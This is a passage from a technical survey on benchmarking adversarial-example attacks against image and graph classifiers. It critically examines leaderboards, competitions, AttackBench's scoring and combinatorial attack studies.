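The model, images and attacks are the same in both columns, but DDN moves from fourth to first and BB from second to last. Pintor and colleagues consider the first kind of tuning fairer but less practical. Across all the networks, FMN won most clearly for ℓ1. For ℓ2 and ℓ∞ it roughly matched its best rival, though under the first kind of tuning it lost narrowly to BB for ℓ∞ on two MNIST networks. It won more often with one setting per dataset.

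The limit of 1,000 queries also disadvantages some attacks more than others. On the MNIST network from Mądry's group, Carlini-Wagner needed 799 queries to get within 10% of its final ℓ2 result, FMN needed 94 and BB needed 24. Carlini-Wagner may still have been improving when the test ended. This measure of speed compares each attack with its own final result, so an attack that gets stuck early at a poor result counts as fast. The time per query also varies between attacks. For ℓ∞ on that network, BB took 16.4 milliseconds per query and FMN took 4.3.

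### How the choices can favour the new attack

The two papers overlap on that MNIST network, and their figures for the older attacks disagree. These are the median ℓ2 sizes, with each attack tuned generously:

| Attack | Brendel and colleagues | Pintor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| FMN | – | 1.23 |
| BB | 1.15 | 1.34 |
| DDN | 1.59 | 1.71 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 3.24 | 4.22 |

FMN beats BB in the second column, but BB's result in the first column is better than FMN's. BB's two results differ by 0.19, which is more than FMN's lead of 0.11 in the second column. One likely cause is that Brendel and colleagues started BB from the closest image that the network labelled differently, while Pintor and colleagues started it from a random image from another class. The settings and the number of repetitions also differed. Hostility to the older attack is an unlikely cause, because Wieland Brendel is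 an author of both papers.

People who invent an attack can bias a comparison without meaning to. They know their own attack best and may have spent months adjusting it on the models in the paper, while the rival attacks come from a software library with recommended settings. They also naturally test for the quality they set out to achieve. Someone who wanted a fast attack will stop all the attacks early, and someone who wanted one that needs little tuning will allow little tuning.

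Chance can also make a new attack look better than it is. Suppose that two attacks are equally strong, and each is equally likely to win any one test. A researcher who tries five independent set-ups will see the new attack win at least one of them 97% of the time (1 − 1/2⁵). If the paper then concentrates on the set-ups that looked promising, readers will wrongly conclude that the new attack is stronger. Both of these papers report many set-ups, including some that the new attack lost, so this is less of a concern for them than for a paper with one table and one model.

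### Leaderboards for one released model

In a contest, the organisers can make several of these choices instead of the attacks' inventors. In late 2017, Mądry's group released two networks trained on adversarial examples, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, and started a leaderboard of white-box attacks on each. All entrants to a leaderboard attacked the same network on the same 10,000 test images, with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Entrants only had to submit their 10,000 changed images, and the organisers checked the bound and measured the network's accuracy.

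Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, proposed MultiTargeted, a form of PGD that aims each restart at a different wrong label. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, proposed output-diversified initialisation (ODI). Before each PGD run, ODI takes two steps that push the logits in a random direction, so the searches start from points with very different logits. Both attacks appear in the table of selected results, whose last column shows how many fewer images the network got right than in the row above. The CIFAR-10 figures from 2019 onwards come from these two papers.

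| Network | Date | Attack | Accuracy | Fewer images right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Nov 2017 | FGSM | 96.36% | – |
| | Nov 2017 | PGD, 100 steps | 92.52% | 384 |
| | Nov 2017 | PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | 89.62% | 290 |
| | Aug 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 88.79% | 83 |
| | Feb 2019 | Interval Attacks | 88.42% | 37 |
| | Aug 2019 | MultiTargeted | 88.36% | 6 |
| | Feb 2020 | PGD with ODI | 88.13% | 23 |
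| | Oct 2020 | PCROS Attack | 88.04% | 9 |
| | Aug 2021 | Guided Local Attack | 88.00% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dec 2017 | FGSM | 55.55% | – |
| | Dec 2017 | PGD, 20 steps | 47.04% | 851 |
| | Aug 2018 | PGD, 20 steps, 10 restarts | 45.21% | 183 |
| | Aug 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 44.71% | 50 |
| | 2019 | FAB | 44.51% | 20 |
| | 2019 | MultiTargeted | 44.03% | 48 |
| | 2020 | PGD with ODI | 44.00% | 3 |

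On MNIST, running PGD from 50 random starts instead of one broke 290 more images. Attacks submitted over the next four years together broke another 162. Restarts also explain most of an apparent advance on CIFAR-10. When the Distributionally Adversarial Attack (which optimises over whole distributions of data) entered the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, it broke 233 more images than single-start PGD. Three days later, the same researcher submitted PGD with ten restarts, which cut the lead to 50.

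Tuning and extra compute account for 141 of the 162 images, so new algorithms contributed less than the list of names suggests. Gowal and colleagues tuned ordinary PGD by choosing among existing optimisers, losses and step sizes. With 100 steps and 50 restarts, ordinary PGD left the MNIST network with 89.62% accuracy, and the tuned version left it with 89.03%. With 1,000 steps and 1,800 restarts, the tuned version reached 88.21%. That was 15 images better than the MultiTargeted entry on the leaderboard, which combined MultiTargeted with the ordinary margin loss. On its own, MultiTargeted left 88.43%, one image worse than Interval Attacks.

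On CIFAR-10 the order was reversed. With the same number of gradient computations, tuned PGD left 44.51% accuracy and MultiTargeted left 44.05%. Gowal and colleagues attribute the reversal to how close each network is to linear. They prove that, for a classifier that is linear within the bound, targeting each wrong label in turn always finds the worst change, whereas a search with the margin loss can start in the wrong place and move towards a label it can never reach. The CIFAR-10 network is nearly linear around its test images, but the MNIST network is not, so many random starts matter more on MNIST than the choice of loss. This explanation is plausible but based on only a few networks. Whether or not it is right, an attack's rank on one leaderboard was a poor guide to its rank on the other.

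The leaderboard rankings also did not reflect how much computation an attack used. On CIFAR-10, PGD with ODI finished only three images ahead of MultiTargeted. A better reason to prefer it is that it took 3,000 steps per image, while Tashiro and colleagues put MultiTargeted at 180,000. A lighter version with 400 steps left the model with 44.45% accuracy, a slightly better result for the attack than tuned PGD achieved with 180,000. The organisers could not have measured computation because entrants submitted images, not programs. An entrant could also merge the results of many runs, and one MNIST entry openly did so.

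The top two attacks on the MNIST leaderboard differ by four images. The leader did better on these 10,000 images, but the gap is weak evidence that it would do better on others. Suppose the leader broke every image that the runner-up broke and four more. If the two attacks were equally strong, all four disagreements would still favor the same attack one time in eight. If the attacks disagreed on 20 images and split them 12 to 8, the evidence would be weaker still.

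### Contests with changing or secret models

A contest can discourage attackers from tuning to one model by changing the models they are scored against. According to *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, the organisers of a 2018 NeurIPS competition designed it as a two-player game in which attacks and defences could adapt to each other. Attacks were scored by their median ℓ2 distance against the five best models, according to AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge Untargeted Attack Track*. The organisers chose a new top five every two weeks. An attack that exploited a quirk of one model could lose its advantage within two weeks, but scores from different two-week periods were no longer directly comparable.

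A competition held with the CVPR 2021 computer vision conference kept some models secret instead. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition*, report that more than 1,600 teams took part. The teams submitted code for untargeted ℓ∞ attacks, with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. There were three stages:

1. The first stage used 15 published defences, 13 for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet, with 1,000 images from each dataset. Eleven of the CIFAR-10 models were wide residual networks, the same broad type as the one on the earlier leaderboard, and that group's defence was among them.
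2. The best 100 teams went on to a second stage, with the same images but 15 other models, which the organisers kept secret.
3. The best 20 teams went on to the final, which used the second-stage models again but 10,000 images from each dataset.

The score was the average share of images that the models misclassified under attack, including those they would have misclassified anyway. An attack had to average fewer than 100 backward passes and 200 forward passes per image, and finish running on all the models within three hours on one GPU. Plain PGD with 100 steps took less than two hours.

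| Team | Final score | First-stage place among these six | Second-stage place among these six |
|---|---|---|---|
| green hand | 51.104 | 1st | 1st |
| UM-SIAT | 50.961 | 3rd | joint 3rd |
| S3L | 50.955 | 5th | 5th |
| BorderLine | 50.895 | 2nd | 2nd |
| Kanra | 50.888 | 4th | joint 3rd |
| BalaBala2020 | 50.887 | 6th | 6th |

The final covered 150,000 combinations of model and image. The winner's lead of 0.143 points comes to about 214 of these, or 14 images per model. Green hand also led both earlier stages, so its first place looks solid, but the order below it looks uncertain. S3L was fifth of these six in the first two stages and came third in the final, while BorderLine fell from second to fourth. Fifth and sixth place differ by at most three combinations.

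All six attacks varied the step size on a schedule, usually starting with large steps and ending with small ones. Five used ODI or a modified version of it. UM-SIAT instead focused on the loss, dividing the logits by the margin to keep the cross-entropy from going flat, much as DLR does. At least five teams also moved compute from one image to another. S3L estimated that about half the images were easy to break and 40% almost impossible, so a better attack would mainly help on the remaining 10%. It first attacked each image with a larger bound, such as 2ε, and gave up on any it still could not break. The winner also abandoned images that looked too difficult. It used up to 17 restarts of 10 to 60 steps each, and could use 170 or more steps on one image only because the limit of 100 was an average.

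BorderLine recorded what each part of its attack contributed in the first stage. Plain PGD scored 46.18. Adding ODI raised this to 51.76, then targeting different labels raised it to 52.09 and momentum to 52.23. Replacing ODI with the team's own initialisation, which pushes the logits towards those of a randomly chosen real image, brought it to 52.40. ODI seems to account for 5.58 of the 6.22 points gained, but the competition report doesn't give the settings of the plain PGD run, so some of those 5.58 points may come from extra restarts or a different loss. The team's initialisation added 0.17 points over ODI on models that the entrants could tune their attacks to, and the report has no such comparison for the secret models.

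This design is much better than a leaderboard for one model because the organisers ran the code themselves, limited the compute and tested the attacks on models that the teams had not seen. But they still used one norm and one ε per dataset. The compute limit also applied to the average across images, which rewarded skill at deciding which images to give up on. That skill is of little use to an attacker who cares about one particular image. Dong and colleagues also restricted the contest to adversarially trained models, partly because these have usable gradients and no randomness, so it would have been a poor test of attacks designed to get past gradient masking.

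## Benchmarks that give every attack the same compute

The CVPR contest rewarded the teams' skill at tuning as well as the algorithms. In AttackBench, which has no teams, Cinà and colleagues ran existing implementations of 20 published attacks under the same compute limit and scored each attack over the whole robustness curve.

### How AttackBench runs the attacks

The 102 implementations come from six public libraries and from the attacks' inventors. The count treats each norm separately, so one library's version of FMN can appear several times. There are 6 implementations for ℓ0, 21 for ℓ1, 42 for ℓ2 and 33 for ℓ∞, all untargeted.

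Five of the nine target models classify CIFAR-10 images. One has no defence, two were trained on adversarial examples, one has a certified defence, and one uses an unusual activation function that masks its gradients. Cinà and colleagues knew that this last model was not truly robust and included it to see which attacks would still succeed. The other four models classify ImageNet photographs. One has no defence and three were trained on adversarial examples. Each attack ran on all 10,000 test images for the CIFAR-10 models and on 5,000 images for the ImageNet models.

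Cinà and colleagues report 815 experiments, but their breakdown adds up to 650. They ran 102 implementations on five models for CIFAR-10, which makes 510, and 35 implementations on four models for ImageNet, which makes 140. A second run of the ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 would account for the missing 165 (33 × 5), but they do not say that this is the reason. 650 is the safer figure to cite. They chose the 35 ImageNet implementations by dropping some that had done poorly on CIFAR-10, so they would have missed an attack that is weak on small images and strong on large ones.

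Each attack may make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes in total through the model per image. An attack that needs one of each per step can therefore run for 1,000 steps. Limiting steps instead would have been less fair, because some attacks do far more work per step. Under ℓ∞, one version of FAB typically made about 360 forward passes and 1,630 backward passes, while FMN made equal numbers of both.

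Cinà and colleagues enforced the limit without changing the attacks' code, by wrapping each model in a program that counts the passes for every image. After 2,000 passes on an image, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can continue without crashing but cannot make progress. The wrapper also keeps the best adversarial example found, because some implementations return their last attempt even if an earlier one was better. Someone using the same library without the wrapper may therefore get a worse result than AttackBench records.

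For fixed-bound attacks, AttackBench must also search for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds on each image. Under ℓ∞ the search starts at 1/255. It doubles ε after a failure or halves it after a success until the outcome changes, then repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest ε that failed and the smallest that succeeded. The search allows ten runs in total. If an attack fails at 1/255 and 2/255 and succeeds at 4/255, seven runs remain, and halving the gap seven times narrows the answer to within about 0.016/255.

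This precision uses up steps because ten runs share the 2,000 passes. PGD gets about 100 steps at each ε, while a minimum-norm attack such as DDN can spend 1,000 steps on one continuous search. Fixed-bound attacks did not lose badly despite this disadvantage.

### The optimality score

AttackBench compares each attack with a hypothetical one that takes the best result from any of the attacks on each image. Sheatsley and colleagues use a similar reference, the Pareto ensemble.

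Let ε₀ be the smallest bound at which the combined attack has broken every image, and let ρ be the model's accuracy without any attack. The area under an attack's robustness curve between 0 and ε₀ is small if the attack breaks many images with small changes. The score on one model, which Cinà and colleagues call local optimality, is

score = (ρ·ε₀ − area for this attack) / (ρ·ε₀ − area for the combined attack)

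An attack scores 0 if it finds no adversarial examples within ε₀, which leaves the full area of ρ·ε₀, and 1 if it matches the best result on every image. Cinà and colleagues average this score over the models and print the resulting global score as a percentage.

Adding up points for each image is an easier way to get the same number. An attack that breaks an image with a change of size d gets ε₀ − d points, or none if d is larger than ε₀. The score is the attack's total divided by the combined attack's total. Images the classifier already got wrong do not count. The table shows this for two attacks and four images, with all sizes in units of 1/255. The combined attack breaks the last image at 8, so ε₀ = 8.

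| Attack | Size of change needed for each image | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 9, 10 | 6 + 5 + 0 + 0 = 11 | 0.92 |
| B | 6, 7, 7, 8 | 2 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 4 | 0.33 |
| A and B combined | 2, 3, 7, 8 | 6 + 5 + 1 + 0 = 12 | 1 |

At ε = 8, the usual bound for CIFAR-10, B breaks all four images and A breaks two. At ε = 4, A still breaks two and B breaks none. The score strongly favours A, even though B succeeds twice as often when a defence is tested at 8/255. Because the score covers the whole curve, A's two very small changes add a lot to its total, while B's two extra successes are so close to ε₀ that they add almost nothing.

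Now add an attack C that needs 2, 3, 4 and 5. The combined attack breaks everything by ε = 5, so ε₀ falls to 5. A's score drops to 5/6, or 0.83, and B's drops to 0, even though neither attack has changed and B still breaks every image at ε = 8. The score therefore measures how far an attack falls short of the best result in the pool, and nobody knows how far that result is from the optimum. If every attack in the pool gets stuck at the same suboptimal solution, the best of them can score 1 and still be far from the optimum.

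Adding an attack can even reverse the order of two attacks already in the pool. Suppose A needs 5, 5, 9 and 9 to break four images, while B needs 6, 6, 5 and 8. With only these two in the pool, B scores 0.78 and A scores 0.67. If someone adds an attack that breaks every image at 6, A still scores 0.67 but B drops to 0.33. AttackBench stores each attack's results, so it can add an attack without rerunning the others, but it has to recompute all the scores. Such reversals are probably rarer in a large pool.

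The most robust image in the test set also strongly affects the scores, because it determines ε₀. If we add a fifth image to the first example, and both A and B can break it only at 50, then ε₀ becomes 50 and the scores become 0.98 for A and 0.96 for B. The attacks still differ greatly at ε = 4 and ε = 8, but those differences are now a small part of a much larger area. Real scores tend to cluster above 90, so a one-point gap in AttackBench could correspond to a much larger gap at the ε that somebody cares about.

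Some of the detailed results do not fit the formula. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network under ℓ2, the TorchAttacks version of APGD made one forward pass per image and no backward passes, so it almost certainly did not search for a perturbation. It succeeded on 5.2% of the images, presumably those the network already misclassified, and should have scored 0. Cinà and colleagues list it at 66.2, just above a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that succeeded on every image. Failures seem to have lowered the calculated scores less than they should under the definition. This casts doubt on the scores of attacks that often fail, but the leading attacks succeed on nearly every image, so their scores should be much less affected.

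### The winners and how secure their lead is

The rankings include PDPGD and ALMA, which are penalty methods like Carlini-Wagner but adjust the penalty weight during the search instead of repeating the search for each weight. They also include APGDt, which runs APGD toward several wrong labels in turn and keeps the best result. The table gives the two highest global scores for each norm and dataset.

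| Norm | CIFAR-10, first | CIFAR-10, second | ImageNet, first | ImageNet, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4 | FMN, 85.3 | σ-zero, 99.8 | FMN, 87.5 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2 | APGD, 90.9 | APGD, 98.0 | PDPGD, 97.3 |
| ℓ2 | DDN and APGD, 92.9 | – | DDN, 98.6 | APGDt, 98.1 |
| ℓ∞ | APGDt, 97.6 | APGD, 97.5 | APGDt, 99.2 | PDPGD and FMN, 98.2 |

Cinà and colleagues conclude in their 2025 summary that σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD consistently outperform the other attacks, but this is true only when each norm is considered separately. σ-zero works only for ℓ0 and DDN only for ℓ2, while PDPGD scored 93.2 under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10 but 39.3 under ℓ0. FMN did not rank first under any norm on CIFAR-10, but it scored between 85 and 91 under all four, so it may be the better choice for someone who wants a single attack for every norm.

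σ-zero won by a wide margin, but it had little competition because the six ℓ0 implementations cover only five attacks. The other leads are small. The higher scores on ImageNet do not mean that the attacks work better there. The pool of attacks was smaller, so each attack had fewer rivals that could beat it, and none of the ImageNet models was chosen for its masked gradients.

The tie under ℓ2 shows how much the choice of models can matter. These are the scores on the five CIFAR-10 models:

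| Model | DDN | APGD | ALMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.0 | 97.9 | 98.9 |
| Certified defence | 88.7 | 81.1 | 82.8 |
| Adversarial training with calibrated confidence | 97.9 | 96.6 | 62.5 |
| Adversarial training with data augmentation | 96.6 | 96.0 | 98.4 |
| Masked gradients | 83.2 | 92.8 | 37.6 |
| Average | 92.9 | 92.9 | 76.0 |

DDN beats APGD on four of the five models, and APGD matches DDN's average only because it does much better on the fifth, which has masked gradients. Without that model, DDN would average 95.3 and APGD 92.9. ALMA scores highest of the three on two models, but its average is poor.

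FAB is a more extreme case. Under ℓ∞, its best version scored between 96.6 and 98.4 on four of the models and 0.6 on the one with masked gradients, for an average of 78.3. If Cinà and colleagues had left that model out, FAB would have come third, behind APGD and APGDt, though neither ranking is wrong in itself.

That fifth result matters mainly to researchers who are testing an unfamiliar defence rather than ordinary adversarially trained models.

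Several of the benchmark's authors also have a stake in the outcome. Jérôme Rony and Ismail Ben Ayed helped invent DDN and ALMA, and they wrote AdvLib, the library behind many of the top implementations. Antonio Cinà, Maura Pintor and Battista Biggio helped invent σ-zero. Public code, a shared limit and default settings leave less room for bias than there usually is when inventors compare their own attacks, and ALMA's low average suggests that they did not favor their own work. Still, Rony and Ben Ayed chose the default settings in AdvLib.

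Newer attacks did not reliably beat older ones. BIM, published in 2016, came third under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10 with a score of 94.6. Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all the leading attacks rescale or project the gradient, so its size does not determine the step size. They also report that no first-placed attack uses a fixed step size, but BIM and PGD both do, and they came third and fourth under ℓ∞. Because the attacks also differ in other ways, comparing whole attacks cannot isolate the effect of the step rule.

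### What success rate hides

AttackBench reports the success rate with ε unlimited, which lets an attacker replace the whole picture. Any working attack should then succeed almost every time, so the rate is mainly a check for faults and a poor measure of quality. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ0, σ-zero and PGD-ℓ0 (a version of PGD for that norm) both succeed on 100% of the images, but σ-zero scores 98.4 and PGD-ℓ0 scores 66.7. PGD-ℓ0 scores lower because it changes more values than necessary. On ImageNet, both again succeed on every image, and the scores are 99.8 for σ-zero and 39.2 for PGD-ℓ0.

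FAB's failure on the model with masked gradients would not show up in this success rate either. FAB fooled the model on 99.9% of the images but scored 0.6, which means nearly all its changes were far larger than the smallest ones known.

The two measures can rank attacks in opposite orders. VFGA, a sparse attack that samples its changes at random, broke 63.6% of the ImageNet images and scored 71.2, while PDPGD broke all of them but scored 53.6. As with attack A in the four-image example, small changes on some images can outweigh failures on others. But VFGA fails often enough that the lenient treatment of failures may have inflated its score.

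A success rate at a realistic ε would be more informative than one with no limit, and it may be more useful than the optimality score for testing a specific claim. The robustness curve contains both, so it is worth checking before relying on either number.

### Speed and default settings

The attacks share a limit on compute, but not all of them reach it. APGDt ranked first under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10 with an average of 1,213 passes per image, about 60% of the limit. VFGA stops early and used 406 passes under ℓ0. It was faster than σ-zero (106 seconds against 292) but scored lower (80.2 against 98.4), and the gap in scores was wider on ImageNet.

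Under ℓ1 on ImageNet, a small sacrifice in quality saves a lot of time:

| Attack | Score | Passes per image | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | 98.0 | 1,366 | 1,086 |
| PDPGD | 97.3 | 1,998 | 339 |
| EAD | 90.7 | 609 | 78 |

PDPGD averaged 1,998 passes, nearly the whole allowance, but took less than a third as long as APGD. EAD, an older penalty method that combines two norms, was about 14 times faster than APGD but 7.3 points worse.

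The number of passes is a poor guide to running time because of the search over ε. This search is slower in the other libraries because only AdvLib lets each image in a batch have its own ε. Under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, Foolbox's BIM took 692 seconds and AdvLib's PGD took 282, although they used almost the same number of passes.

AttackBench also measures quality only at the end of the 2,000 passes. The ranking of attacks can depend on when the test stops, as it did for PGD and BB, so a researcher who can run only 50 passes per image, for example to attack every batch during training, cannot tell from these scores which attack to use.

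Carlini-Wagner was the only attack whose settings Cinà and colleagues had to change. They shortened its long search over penalty weights to fit the compute limit. Even with the shorter search, the AdvLib version scored 96.0 on the undefended CIFAR-10 network under ℓ2, close to the best attack's 98.9.

For the other attacks, default settings save the organisers from choosing, but they can suit the test badly. The ART library restarts APGD from five random points by default, while the original version uses one. Under AttackBench's limit, the restarts use up passes at the same ε, so the search ends before trying smaller values. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, ART's version scored about 26, against 90.9 for the original. Someone testing a defence at a single fixed ε might well prefer five restarts.

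Cinà and colleagues also found a gap of almost 60 points between two versions of APGD on ImageNet. AdvLib's version scored 95.9 under ℓ2 and 97.0 under ℓ∞, while the original scored 36.2 and 39.1. They note that AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default and the original uses cross-entropy. The loss alone does not convincingly explain the gap, because the original scored slightly higher on CIFAR-10 under both norms. Their summary of the ℓ2 results on ImageNet also contradicts the gap by listing the two versions as performing similarly.

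BB won or tied almost every test in its inventors' comparison, but in AttackBench, Foolbox's version of it came last or next to last under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10. BB has to start from an image that the model already gets wrong. On the undefended network under ℓ2, it made 634 forward passes and no backward passes, and succeeded on 5.4% of the images, so it apparently almost never found a starting point. On a model where it succeeded on 92% of the images under ℓ∞, it scored 90.7. Its low rank therefore reflects how this version starts more than how well BB follows the boundary.

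Cinà and colleagues promise a continuously updated leaderboard, but in September 2025 the project page by Cinà, Rony and Pintor still described the same 20 attacks and 102 implementations as the original study. The scores given here were published in April 2025, and any later entry could change them. The models and test images are public, so a future entrant could tune an attack to them or store the answers in the attack's code. Cinà and colleagues suggest a hidden check on other images to guard against this.

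### Equal conditions outside white-box image attacks

Some transfer attacks compute a change to the input on several surrogate models and then refine it with a few queries to the target. *TransferBench* (Brau, 2025) compared such attacks under shared conditions in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The comparison included robust targets and baselines that don't use queries for refinement. Contrary to earlier reports, the refinement brought little or no benefit.

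Graph neural networks provide a test in another domain. They classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations, using each node's features and connections. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 453,000 experiments on six graphs. The authors count seven attacks, apparently including their own simple baseline, L1D-RND, which uses the nodes' features and numbers of connections, but no gradients, to choose which edges to change.

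The attacker may add or remove edges and alter node features, and the sum of all the changes must not exceed a bound Δ:

Σ |X − X′| + Σ |A − A′| ≤ Δ

X holds the features and A records which nodes are connected, with 1 for an edge and 0 for none. Adding or removing one edge counts as 1 toward Δ, so for edges Δ works like a limit on the ℓ0 norm. With Δ = 1, the attacker can change one edge.

The attacker knows the training data and labels but not the target model, and computes the attack on a surrogate model. Evasion attacks change the graph after the model has been trained, while poisoning attacks change it before training. Each attack aims at one chosen node and succeeds if the model gives that node any wrong label.

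Ngo and colleagues equalized tuning and data across attacks, but not the number of passes. They tuned target models and surrogates over the same ranges of settings, used the same five random splits of the data for every attack, and repeated each test three times. Most earlier studies attacked the 10 nodes that the model classified most confidently, the 10 it classified least confidently, and 20 chosen at random. Ngo and colleagues argue that this leaves out too many well-connected nodes, which are harder to attack, and so inflates success rates. Their own 50 nodes include the 10 with the most connections and the 10 with the fewest.

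The table shows the percentage of nodes misclassified with Δ = 1 on two citation graphs, Cora and Citeseer. The first four columns of results are for a standard undefended network, and the last is for a defence called GNNGuard.

| Attack | Cora, evasion | Cora, poisoning | Citeseer, evasion | Citeseer, poisoning | Citeseer, evasion, GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD | 32.1 | 32.8 | 34.5 | 34.3 | 3.1 |
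| Nettack | 29.6 | 33.5 | 28.1 | 36.4 | 4.7 |
| GOttack | 28.5 | 33.3 | 25.6 | 34.3 | 4.7 |
| PGD | 29.3 | 31.7 | 25.5 | 30.8 | 3.1 |
| FGA | 27.9 | 30.0 | 25.5 | 31.9 | 3.3 |
| SGA | 26.3 | 29.3 | 23.5 | 25.2 | 4.0 |
| L1D-RND | 13.2 | 15.5 | 15.2 | 16.3 | 4.7 |

Against the undefended network, PR-BCD leads both evasion tests and Nettack leads both poisoning tests. Nettack, one of the first attacks on graphs, beats the later GOttack and SGA in all four tests. SGA was designed for large graphs, so it may be less successful because it favors speed.

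Many of these differences are too small to support a ranking. Each percentage comes from 750 attempts (50 nodes, five splits and three repetitions), so Nettack's lead over GOttack in the Cora poisoning test is a single attempt. Against GNNGuard on Citeseer, the simple baseline ties for first and PR-BCD ties for last, but only 1.6 points separate first from last, and the results vary by two to four points between runs.

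Ngo and colleagues report that the choice of nodes and the training of the target model can completely distort how well attacks appear to perform, and they say they do not intend to rank the attacks. Their results support the view that no single ranking holds across evasion, poisoning and defended models. This is a weaker claim than saying that fair treatment overturned an established ranking. The low success rates against GNNGuard are not strong evidence that the defence works, because the attacks in the table were not adapted to it.

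## Experiments that take attacks apart and recombine them

AttackBench could not isolate the effect of a step rule, because the attacks it ranked also differed in other ways. To learn what one part contributes, a researcher has to swap that part and keep the others fixed. Sheatsley and colleagues did this by breaking eight well-known attacks into parts and running every combination of the parts.

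### How six choices make 576 attacks

Building an attack in their scheme takes six choices:

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | cross-entropy, Carlini-Wagner loss, DLR, none | 4 |
| Pixel weighting | JSMA's, DeepFool's, none | 3 |
| Norm that shapes each step | ℓ0, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | 3 |
| Random start | on, off | 2 |
| Change of variables | on, off | 2 |
| Optimiser | plain gradient steps, Adam, APGD's, FAB's | 4 |

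There are 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 576 combinations. JSMA is an early ℓ0 attack that changes one pixel at a time, picking the pixel that best lowers the true label's score while raising the other labels' scores. An attack with no loss follows the gradient of the true label's logit. Carlini and Wagner's change of variables keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, and Adam is a common optimiser that gives each pixel its own step size.

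Eight of the 576 combinations are JSMA, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner, FAB, BIM, PGD and two versions of APGD, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with the DLR loss. Sheatsley and colleagues count the other 568 as new, but Croce and Hein had already used one of them, APGD with the DLR loss and ℓ2 steps.

### What the combinations did on MNIST

The first test measured how large a change each attack needed to push an undefended MNIST network's accuracy below 1%. Each attack ran for 1,000 steps in ten trials, and the table gives the median size of that change on a normalised scale. There were 192 combinations for each norm.

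| Norm | Attack | Rank | Size needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | Best combination | 1 | 0.10 |
| | JSMA | 30 | 0.17 |
| ℓ2 | Best combination | 1 | 0.12 |
| | Carlini-Wagner | 69 | 0.24 |
| | DeepFool | 136 | never succeeded |
| | FAB | 137 | never succeeded |
| ℓ∞ | Best combination | 1 | 0.22 |
| | APGD with DLR | 17 | 0.24 |
| | BIM | 40 | 0.28 |
| | APGD with cross-entropy | 48 | 0.29 |
| | PGD | 49 | 0.29 |

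The best combinations resemble known attacks. The best ℓ2 combination is APGD with the DLR loss and no random start. The version with a random start, which Croce and Hein had used, came second with the same perturbation size after rounding. The best ℓ∞ combination is APGD with cross-entropy, DeepFool's pixel weighting and no random start. Its perturbations were only 8% smaller than those of the best known attack.

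Carlini-Wagner's 69th place is weak evidence about the original attack, which searches for the right penalty weight c on each image. Sheatsley and colleagues fixed c at 1 because the search would have made the attack too slow to compare with the rest.

DeepFool and FAB did worst of the known attacks by this measure, even though their robustness curves fall almost vertically, because they broke nearly all the images with tiny changes but never broke the last few. An attack that lowers accuracy to 1.5% with very small changes fails this test, while one that needs changes three times as large to reach 0.9% passes. Sheatsley and colleagues say the result confounded them and conclude that a "race to 0 % accuracy" is a poor way to judge attacks.

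The two curves are also almost identical, because FAB is used in this study with zero weight on the projection from the original image. Without that projection, FAB is close to DeepFool with an extra step back toward the original image after each success.

The full ranking also includes pairs of attacks that differ in only one part, which comparisons of whole attacks lack. The next table starts from PGD under ℓ∞ and changes one part at a time.

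| Change to PGD | Size needed |
|---|---|
| DeepFool's pixel weighting | 0.23 |
| DLR in place of cross-entropy | 0.25 |
| No random start (this is BIM) | 0.28 |
| None | 0.29 |
| APGD's optimiser | 0.29 |
| Adam | 0.36 |
| Change of variables | 0.86 |
| FAB's optimiser | never succeeded |

As in Croce and Hein's own experiments, changing the loss helped more than switching to APGD's step rule, which made no difference here. The change of variables greatly weakened the attack, although it came from one of the strongest attacks of its time. Carlini and Wagner designed it for a slow ℓ2 search, and it apparently doesn't suit steps that use only the sign of the gradient.

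A random start barely weakens an attack under ℓ∞ but weakens it a lot under ℓ0, because it changes nearly every pixel slightly and ℓ0 counts every changed pixel equally, however small the change. One of the best ℓ0 combinations needed a perturbation of size 0.10 without a random start and 0.60 with one.

### The Pareto ensemble and the price of time

Sheatsley and colleagues prefer to judge an attack over its whole robustness curve, which plots the model's accuracy against the size of the change. At each size, they take the lowest accuracy that any attack achieves. These points form the curve of an imaginary attack that they call the Pareto ensemble. A real attack's score is the area between its curve and this one, so a smaller score is better. None of the 576 attacks was best at every size.

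The Pareto ensemble is a weaker reference than AttackBench's because it uses one attack for all the images at a given size of change, while AttackBench's uses the best attack for each image. Suppose two attacks each break five images out of ten at the same size, and break eight different images between them. The Pareto ensemble leaves accuracy at 50%, while using the best attack for each image leaves it at 20%. Sheatsley and colleagues describe their ensemble as an upper bound on attack performance, but it bounds only what any single attack from the set can do at each size.

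They also let the attacker care about time:

cost = size of the change + θ · computing time

When θ is 0, only the size of the change matters, as in most studies. Sheatsley and colleagues raised θ to 2 in steps of 0.1. Suppose one attack needs a change of 0.12 and takes 0.10 units of time, while another needs 0.24 and takes 0.02. Each attack's total is its change plus θ times its time, and the lower total is better. The first attack is better at θ = 0, where the totals are 0.12 and 0.24. The second is better once θ passes 1.5, and at θ = 2 the totals are 0.32 and 0.28.

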